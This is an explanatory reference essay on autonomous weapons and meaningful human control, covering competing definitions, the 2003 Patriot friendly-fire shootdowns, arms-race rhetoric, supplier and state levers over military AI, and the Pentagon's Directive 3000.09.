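# Human control of autonomous weapons and the division of authority between states and technology companies

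## What autonomous weapons are, what human control means, and where companies come in

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have relied on such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to aim at. Advances in sensors, computing and artificial intelligence now let armed forces automate much more of their targeting. Private companies supply much of that technology, and some continue to run it after the sale. Governments, companies, lawyers and campaigners therefore argue about who controls these systems in practice, who may limit their use, and who is accountable when an attack kills the wrong people.

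### Three kinds of system

The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that fires at missiles approaching a ship, is an autonomous weapon. Once a sailor switches it on, it can pick out a missile and fire without anyone touching the controls.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or kinds of target, that a human operator has selected. A simple example is the JDAM, an American bomb that uses satellite signals to steer to coordinates someone has entered.

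A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire on them. A person formally decides on the attack. The best-known reported example is Lavender, the Israeli targeting software that +972 Magazine described in April 2024.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) argue that the main difference between the two kinds of system is how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher can fire at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. They add that this distinction can blur in practice. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds may contribute very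 little to the decision.

Governments and organizations disagree about which weapons count as "autonomous". The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) uses a broad definition in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), close to the one that opened this section. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the law of war, and Human Rights Watch use similar definitions. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this definition covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar transmitters, and even landmines. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a narrower definition in 2017, reserving the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and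 no plans for any.

Lundgren and Wood object that such definitions settle a political question by choice of words. They object equally to definitions that include self-learning. A weapon that rewrites its own program could hardly pass the testing the law requires, so anyone who accepts such a definition has already accepted a ban. They propose a broad base definition to which users add what matters for their purpose, such as which functions run without a person and whether the weapon targets people or objects.

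No definition fully settles what it means for an operator to have "selected" a target. For example, a commander might send a drone to search a square of land two kilometres on each side for 30 minutes and attack any radar vehicle it finds. The drone could count as semi-autonomous because the commander has selected a kind of target and a place, but it is autonomous on the broad definition because it picks the individual vehicle. The second reading is safer because no person has seen the vehicle that the drone will hit.

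### The targeting cycle and the points of control

Armies plan attacks in a targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting the aims; identifying and listing targets and choosing the means of attack; carrying out the mission; and assessing the result. The phases overlap and repeat. Within the mission phase, air forces often use a more detailed sequence of find, fix (establish where and what the target is), track, target (choose the weapon and clear the attack), engage and assess. An autonomous weapon operates only in the mission phase, but decision-support systems can be used in several phases, so they can shape an attack long before launch.

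People can exercise control at many points, some of them well before the cycle starts. For the drone they look like this:

| Point of control | What people settle | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which sensor patterns count as a radar vehicle; what the drone does when it loses its link | Company engineers, working to a military specification |
| Testing | How often the drone takes a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle, and in what conditions | Company and military testers |
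| Mission limits | The square, the 30 minutes, the number of warheads | The commander and staff |
| Approval | Whether an attack in this place at this time is lawful and worth making | The commander, with legal advice |
| Supervision | Whether the drone is still doing what the commander intended | An operator, while the link holds |
| Stopping | Recall or abort | An operator, or a timer that engineers built in |

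The usual shorthand reduces human control to the role of one person. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot fire until a person acts. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can act alone while a person watches and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, sets out these labels and applies them to a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. According to the entry, being able to switch the gun off does not put a commander on the loop, because the gun still selects and engages targets by itself. The entry treats the difference between "on" and "out" as one of degree. Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, both allow human control, but a person monitors and reacts far more slowly than the machine does. Sources also define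 the terms differently. The entry equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous, while the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

The phrase "in the loop" doesn't reliably indicate human control either. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but may know nothing about the target.

### What the law requires of the people who attack

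International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires them to take constant care to spare civilians by checking the target, choosing means that reduce the harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, chiefly Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57.

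A military radar vehicle is ordinarily a lawful target, but it may not be one while a full bus is parked beside it.

Article 36 (2016), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons and coined the phrase "meaningful human control", argues that machines run a process and do not apply law. A human commander has to foresee the results of that process well enough to judge whether the attack is legal. The organisation therefore thinks writers are confused when they discuss whether a machine could "follow" these rules, as they often do.

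### Four accounts of human control

Article 36 began from two premises. Almost nobody accepts a machine that applies force under no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding, does not supply that control. "Meaningful" merely marks the threshold between the two, and the organisation conceded that "sufficient" or "appropriate" would leave the same work to do. (The Pentagon's own standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack.)

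Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, filled in the content with four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings;
- timely human action, with a chance to intervene in time;
- accountability to some standard.

They spread these over the periods before, during and after the fighting, so design and training count as well as the moment of launch.

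This has two consequences for the drone. First, Article 36 argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer run make the outcome less predictable and so reduce control. A wide patch of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small patch of town. Second, since people must judge each "attack" in the legal sense, a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgment. Otherwise a commander could call a whole campaign one attack, find its total harm acceptable, and never examine the unlawful strikes within it. The argument is good, but it depends on how much a single attack can include, which nobody has settled. Both Article 36 and Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can hit several objects, but Roff and Moyes leave open how far apart in space and time those objects may be.

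Critics object to the standard for opposite reasons. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* objects that the law already obliges commanders to gather information about the target, the place and the weapon's effects, so this element adds nothing. A critique on the ICRC's law and policy blog (2018) doubts that people can meet the conditions, given the limits of human attention at a computer, the way algorithms reach their outputs, and the speed at which they act. If the second critique is right, the standard is not redundant, because it would rule out some weapons that a looser reading of the law allows.

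Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, came to the problem from the debate on free will. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control.

The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The test is what the system would do if those facts were different. They cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very successfully, but researchers found that it was tracking the snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

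The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system did can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash and still be responsible for it, because the driver chose to drink. Similarly, a commander who never checked a weapon's limits, or designers who made checking impossible, can be responsible for the weapon's error.

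In their account, the reasons a weapon must track can be those of a designer, programmer or legislator instead of the operator. They treat whose reasons should prevail when these people disagree as a separate moral question, which they do not answer. That question becomes important once companies are involved. An AI model that declines an order because its maker trained it to do so is responding to human reasons, though not the commander's.

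Merel Ekelhof, who spoke with more than 50 practitioners for her research on targeting, thinks much of this debate focuses on the wrong person. Her *Autonomous weapons* (2018) describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound with JDAMs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Planners have already described the target, fixed its coordinates, estimated the civilian harm and chosen the bombs. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to within range and presses the release when the computer signals, after which the bombs guide themselves. The pilot probably never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal analysis.

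This is a routine mission with a crewed aircraft, yet the pilot's part in it looks uncomfortably like the button-pressing that Article 36 rejects. Ekelhof argues that control is distributed among many people in the targeting cycle, so the useful question is how the military organisation secures control over its critical decisions. Roff and Moyes would disagree in part, because they place the duty to exercise control at the tactical level, that of the individual attack, and deny that orders from higher up can replace it. In the F-16 case, higher-level staff had vetted the target before take-off, so either the raid lacked meaningful human control or the tactical rule is too strict. Ekelhof's description is more realistic, but she does not dwell on the risk that when control is shared, each person can assume that someone else did the checking.

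The newest proposal, *Meaningful Human Command* by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), drops the word "control". They argue that constant oversight wastes the speed of autonomous systems and fails whenever an enemy jams the link. Under their proposal, commanders would treat machines somewhat as Western armies treat subordinate officers. The commander would state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would work out the rest.

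Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%, the report does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The message reaches the commander partway through the detour, and he or she approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as sound initiative. It probably is for an ambulance, but a limit that a weapon could exceed when the radio fails would be much less useful. They also define human control more narrowly than the people who introduced the concept, as one operator's direct oversight of a system and ability to intervene. Roff, in a later piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, wrote that the early arguments for meaningful human control never entailed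 physical control over the weapon, and that the idea covers all the structures people build to manage war.

### The drone in the two-kilometre square

None of the four accounts discusses the drone, but their conditions can be applied to it. Suppose staff officers know of one radar vehicle in the square, the land is open farmland with a single road, and the drone carries two warheads. If testers have examined the drone well and the commander understands it, the launch can meet the conditions of all four accounts. Their conclusions differ when the mission does not go to plan.

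At minute 12, the drone finds a second radar vehicle that nobody knew about, a kilometre from the first. For Article 36, this is most likely a new attack on an object that no person has assessed, and the drone should not proceed alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not object to the lack of a human assessment, provided that the drone really does recognise military radars and that the commander wanted all of them destroyed. On Ekelhof's approach, the answer depends on whether the planners estimated civilian harm for the whole square or only around the vehicle they knew of. Under human command, the drone attacks, because commanders delegate the task so that it can find and attack targets they did not know about.

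Suppose jamming cuts a drone's communication link at minute 15. Hepworth and colleagues designed their model for this situation, and they intend the drone to carry on within its orders. Article 36 holds that a system running for a longer period may need a way to stop it. Half an hour might be acceptable over empty fields but would not be over a town. Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene, so an automatic return on loss of signal could meet their requirement.

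At minute 25 a bus stops beside the second vehicle. Engineers built the drone to find radars, and it does not register buses. The tracking condition fails here, and it had already failed before launch, because it concerns what the drone would do if the facts changed. A commander who checked only the map and the clock could have missed this. Article 36 would ask whether the commander understood that blind spot and knew about the road. Ekelhof's approach focuses on the planner who drew the square across the road.

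### Who supplies the parts

The drone cannot recognise buses because of decisions its designers made, perhaps years before the commander drew the square. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a "latecomer" for this reason. Roff and Moyes want accountability to extend to the organisations that produce such systems, and doubt that designers will build in human control unless outsiders expect it.

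Those organisations form layers. The bottom layer is chips, from designers such as Nvidia. The next is the cloud, the rented data centres of Amazon, Microsoft or Google, where developers train software and militaries store and search intelligence. The third is AI models, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic or from smaller firms that train a model to recognise one kind of object. An integrator, such as Palantir, then combines models, data and maps into a product that an officer can use. The weapon maker builds the weapon itself, as RTX does with Phalanx. Communications networks connect the layers, and one company may work in several layers. The drone might not need the cloud in flight, but still depend on it for training and for the intelligence behind its mission.

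Some of these suppliers did not set out to make weapons. *Warfare* notes that the computer vision in a self-driving car is similar to what a weapon needs to find a target, so consumer companies also advance the military technology.

A supplier, meaning any private company that provides one of these layers to a military, has several ways to influence use:

- **Contract terms.** It can write in usage restrictions, which are limits on what the customer may do with the product, or it can accept "all lawful uses" and add no limit of its own. A restriction is weak if the company cannot see what happens on a secret network.
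- **Trained refusals.** A model developer can train a model to decline certain requests. This works even where the company sees nothing, but crudely: the model may refuse a lawful request and miss a harmful one in innocent wording.
- **Updates.** New software can repair a fault or change what a system will do. It can also make last year's test results a poor guide to this year's product.
- **Cutting access.** A company can switch off a cloud account, a network or a model that it hosts. It cannot switch off a bomb in a warehouse, and usually not a model that the customer runs on its own machines.
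- **Engineers on site.** Company staff who tune and repair a system learn how the customer uses it, and the system may decline without them.

The state has its own means:

- **Specification.** It can demand an approval step, an abort command or a record of every decision, and refuse delivery if tests fail.
- **Purchase.** It chooses whom to pay and what to buy. Ownership of code and data leaves it far freer than a subscription.
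- **Law.** It can ban a weapon, license exports, or require legal review before a weapon enters service.
- **Compulsion.** Under the Defense Production Act, for instance, the US government can make companies put its orders first. It can also issue a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts.
- **Changing supplier.** It can go to a competitor or build its own, at a cost that rises with every system that depends on the old product.

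A government can fire artillery shells it has bought without the manufacturer's consent, but if it rents an AI model by the month, it needs the company to keep the service running. The company can decide to stop providing the service, or change the model, in the middle of a war. Despite this dependence, the legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind the people who plan and decide on the attack, even when a supplier's engineers made the choices that determined what the weapon could recognise.

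## How technology and politics shape each other: the example of Patriot air defence

A supplier's engineers may decide what a weapon can recognise years before anyone fires it, but governments set the requirements, based on the enemies they fear. Scholars have argued for decades about whether technology shapes politics or politics shapes technology, and their answers suggest different places to intervene. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, is a good test case. In 2003 its crews shot down two friendly aircraft, and several official bodies investigated how it happened.

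### Determinism, construction and co-production

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own, and that politics and armies have to adapt to it. Few scholars defend it in a pure form, but officials often talk this way. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, as saying in 2019 that with the speeds and reaction times of modern missile defence "there's no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence". If he is right, a force that required a person to approve every shot would lose the battle.

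Instrumentalists hold that technology is a neutral tool whose effects depend on who uses it and for what. Social constructionists agree that people are in charge but focus on an earlier stage, when groups compete over the design. The best-known military study of this kind is *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. MacKenzie showed that laboratories, companies and armed services had to fight for greater accuracy, which was not inevitable, and that some wanted it more than others. The US Navy accepted modest accuracy in its first submarine missiles, which it intended for threatening cities, and sought much greater accuracy once it wanted to destroy hardened silos.

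MacKenzie also described a "certainty trough", in which the people who trust a technology most are often committed users who work too far from its builders to hear their doubts.

Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that technical objects can be political in two ways. People can design an object so that it settles a dispute in a community. His example was a set of low bridges on Long Island, which he said kept out buses and therefore the poorer New Yorkers who rode them (historians have since disputed the story). Other technologies require, or strongly favour, a particular arrangement of power, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. The distinction matters for weapons because a government can order engineers to change a design choice, but if the weapon cannot work without a feature, the government must accept that feature or give up the weapon.

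Co-production is the view that technologies and political orders shape each other. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, set it out in *States of Knowledge* (2004), where she argued that the ways people know the world are inseparable from the ways they choose to live in it. She and Sang-Hyun Kim later added the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared visions of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about and that institutions keep alive. In their comparison of nuclear power in two countries, American officials presented the state as the responsible keeper of a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented the same technology as a means of national development. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, a collection published in 2025, finds a similar process in its own field, where people rely on imagination because they do not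 agree on how autonomous these weapons are.

### Where Patriot's automatic mode came from

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station with two operators, and several missile launchers. Software sorts each object on the radar into a category, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar), and displays it as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

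John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls the automatic mode mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence what the software did. An engineer at one of the main contractors told him that the developers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft hardly counted. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is far more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

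The Army's view changed in 1991. It had upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which leave operators too little time to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds. Official figures credited them with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. Bode and Watts recount that a congressional report put the true figure below 9%. The Army was nevertheless confident after the war, and over the next 12 years it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

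Hawley had set out the dangers in a 1992 paper and raised them with the people developing the system and its training, without success. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything. MacKenzie's trough fits the situation well. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it detected. Yet Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that little of this reached operator training, and that the units that depended on the system trusted it without question.

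### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They then launched a missile, which killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

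The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found many contributing causes:

- The software's profile of an anti-radiation missile drew on models from all over the world, so it was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board thought it should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Had they waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
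- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
- The battery lacked one set of IFF codes that every coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's other, encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the airmen did not know.

The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. With a minute, the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery what it could see, but ten seconds would have left them little choice except to believe the symbol. The longer estimate is probably better, because the board had witness statements from both countries and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. By the board's account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so they were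 "in the loop" in the usual sense. This made little difference, because almost everything they knew about the target came from the software that had misclassified it.

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman distinguishes between hitting a target precisely and identifying it correctly. Advocates of automation often blur the two. The missile that destroyed the Tornado hit the aircraft it was aimed at, but that aircraft had been misidentified.

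After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because they were still in automatic mode, his order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, died while returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

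The precaution had added a human step, but its effect depended on a software setting that the tactical director either did not know about or forgot. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but it did not explain how.

### What the investigators blamed

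No one was disciplined over the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules, in "perceived self-defense". In the F/A-18 case, Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair. In *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, Ricks (2004) quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted. The two accounts are compatible, since the head of Central Command had the findings reviewed before their release.

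The Army's investigators did criticise the institution. Hawley's 2007 report quotes their judgment that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army had already admitted in a briefing, covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

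The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign and judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending and almost certainly stopped at least eight. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. The board criticised the poor performance of IFF, the weak links between air defence systems, and an operating method that was "largely automatic". That method suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control.

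Patriot could look either dangerous or excellent, depending on whether its errors were counted per engagement or per sortie. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%, which the Army found unacceptable. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two errors are a rate of one in 20,500. This comparison is only a rough guide, since many sorties never came near a Patriot battery and the F/A-18 began as a false track. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a tiny error rate per sortie can account for a large share of engagements. Automation that is acceptable in a mass missile attack can therefore be unacceptable when most aircraft overhead are friendly, even if the software is the same.

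Determinism explains part of this history, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to handle each step, and no policy could change that. Political and military choices better explain why the Army used the same mode among so many friendly aircraft. MIT Technology Review attributed the large deployment, 40 American batteries and 22 from allies, to flawed intelligence about the strength of Iraq's forces.

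Yet nobody chose the combination that killed three airmen. The developers included a mode from the nuclear age that the Army at first told units not to use. Commanders turned it on in 1991 for a good reason, and a disputed success made its use normal. The Army then cut the training that crews would have needed to question it. Hawley writes that developers and users "edged into" the situation "by degrees". Co-production fits this sequence best because each step changed what the next group of people took for granted.

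### From practice to norm

Bode and Watts think that something similar has happened to the standard of human control. The idea comes from earlier work by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who argued in 2018 that norms about the use of force, meaning shared ideas of what is appropriate, can grow out of what armed forces repeatedly do as well as what diplomats negotiate. The concern, as described in an article on E-International Relations, is that practices of warfare that compromise human control gradually become accepted.

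Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used. They used manufacturers' brochures, government documents, think-tank reports and press coverage to record how quickly each system could respond and how many targets it could handle at once. Several short-range systems can reportedly go from detection to firing in about six seconds. Bode and Watts then studied the failures of four systems: Patriot in 2003; the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988; the Buk missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014; and the Iranian battery that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

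They conclude that as states automated more tasks, operators moved from controlling the weapon to watching it, with too little time, information or training to challenge it. After each disaster, officials tended to blame human error or promise a technical fix, so the division of labour between operators and machines was not examined. By the time governments began to debate autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, decades of practice had lowered the standard for human control.

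The strongest evidence for this is that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to operate within the bounds of meaningful human control. American law is further evidence. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials treated the requirement as met even if it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

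The rest of the argument is weaker. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they worked without secret performance data or rules of engagement, and that militaries may not use every automatic function they own. A catalogue of what machines can do does not show how much control people exercised in 1980 or in 2020. All four case studies are disasters, with no comparison to crews who correctly held fire, and they don't all support the same conclusion. The crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct instrument readings, and the Iranian battery was probably in manual mode. The campaigners said they tolerated these weapons because they mostly attack munitions, within tight limits, and a person can override them. Those reasons, rather than gradual acceptance of existing practice, may explain their tolerance.

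Events after 2003 are mixed evidence too. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence, and a similar restriction was still in force in 2017. Trainers added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the software's classifications. These changes would not have happened if the norm only ever weakened. But the Army barely lengthened the training, and crews testing new software kept making the same kinds of mistake. The study gives good grounds to think that practice influences standards, but much weaker grounds to think that it has lowered them steadily everywhere. Either way, its recommendation that governments examine the weapons they already have still holds. Watts later urged the British Parliament to act on this in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, and asked Britain to bring its definition of autonomous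 weapons into line with those of partners such as the United States.

### The AI arms race as an argument

Expectations about the next war also influence what armies buy. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described the general process, which they called securitisation. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as the nation, and an audience accepts that it justifies measures outside normal politics. If the audience doesn't accept this, the issue has not been securitised, and there has only been an attempt to do so.

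Official and company texts about AI often follow this pattern. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". In January 2025 the AI company Scale AI told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

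The argument behind the slogans is that a rival is building military AI and will not stop, and that whoever builds it first will gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage. On this view, the country should loosen restrictions, long tests and human approvals because they slow the work down, and it should buy faster.

Governments have a serious case for the first steps of the arms-race argument. China does invest heavily in military AI, and a state that waits for proof of an enemy's capability may not get it until a battle. Even Hawley, a critic, accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm human operators and that defending against one requires a high degree of automation. The later steps are more doubtful. Patriot was fast and lethal in 2003, but after it shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took it out of the fight because nobody could trust it near friendly aircraft. A military that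 fields a weapon too hastily can lose the use of it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but that fear of falling behind could still push states to field unsafe systems. On this view, the arms-race story does some harm even where it is wrong, because each side takes the other's talk of a race as evidence that there is one.

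Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling* (2025) that the venture capital model leads defence investors and founders to promote a vision of future war in which their products are urgently needed, and to press for faster purchasing. Venture capital funds back many young companies, expect most to disappoint, and depend on a few that grow enormously. In defence, that growth has to come largely from government budgets. This incentive is real, but it is hard to show how much it has changed any particular decision. Venture capital can also benefit the state, because a start-up may develop a product at its investors' risk before the military pays for it. And Patriot, which came from the established contractor Raytheon, was oversold without venture capital.

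In June 2025 the US Army further blurred the line between buyer and seller by commissioning four technology executives directly as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI and by then an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted part-time advice from people it could not hire full-time. It had done something similar in 1942, when it made William Knudsen, who had run General Motors, a lieutenant general to speed up war production. Critics see a conflict of interest, because the officers advise an institution to which their companies sell or hope to sell. Even an executive who stays out of every contract can influence what the Army believes it needs, which is the kind of influence that a theory of co-production would lead researchers to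 look for.

### Objections to co-production

As a general outlook, co-production is close to unfalsifiable because it can explain opposite outcomes. If the Army gives operators less control, practice has shaped the norm, and if it gives them more, politics has shaped the technology. The theory is therefore more useful for tracing histories than for making predictions. Narrower claims based on it can still be proved wrong. For example, Bode and Watts would have been wrong if diplomats and campaigners had condemned existing air defences as soon as the debate began.

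Another complaint is that co-production plays down physical limits. Operators have little time to respond to a ballistic missile, and a change in attitudes will not give them more. Complexity also sets limits. Scharre (2016) argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that testers cannot check every way a complex weapon might interact with its surroundings, so some risk of failure always remains. Co-production has to accept these limits. But the speed of a missile does not explain why the software recognised some missile types and not others, or why a battery was sent to war ahead of its communications equipment.

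The strongest objection to the idea that technology and politics shape each other is that it makes it hard to say who decided, and so who is responsible. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament in 2004 that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado. This was accurate, but it left nobody in particular to answer for the deaths of its two airmen. Hawley replies by tracing the crews' failings to specific decisions that concept developers, software engineers, procedure writers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Without using any theory of co-production, *Machine Failing* (2024) similarly argues that the Pentagon often outsources software development to contractors and limits what the eventual users can contribute, and it treats the Patriot shootdowns as one result.

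Tracing a history in this way can show that more people were responsible, rather than leaving no one responsible, provided that someone recorded who made each choice. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes creating such a record in advance. It describes the main risks of these weapons as "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress can review the design choices while there is still time to change them.

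## The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons

Since 2012 the Pentagon has required senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before engineers develop them and again before troops use them. The rules are in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy it reissued that January. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does one or the other. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it, and much of the text describes how officials can approve an autonomous weapon. Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 version to reporters, told them that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

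Horowitz also called the new version "not a major policy change". The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly because its drafters added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to guide weapons programmes through the review.

### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive defines autonomous weapons broadly and semi-autonomous weapons narrowly. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected either individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count as a group. The Pentagon would therefore classify the radar-hunting drone in the two-kilometre square as autonomous, because the commander has chosen only a type of target.

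The way people use a weapon can also decide its category. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed craft or anything that is not a weapon system. Software that only recommends targets therefore seems to fall outside it, even if officers rely heavily on it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but much military software helps to find or rank targets, and three senior officials could not review all of it.

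### Human judgment, testing, and limits of time and area

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to launch a weapon.

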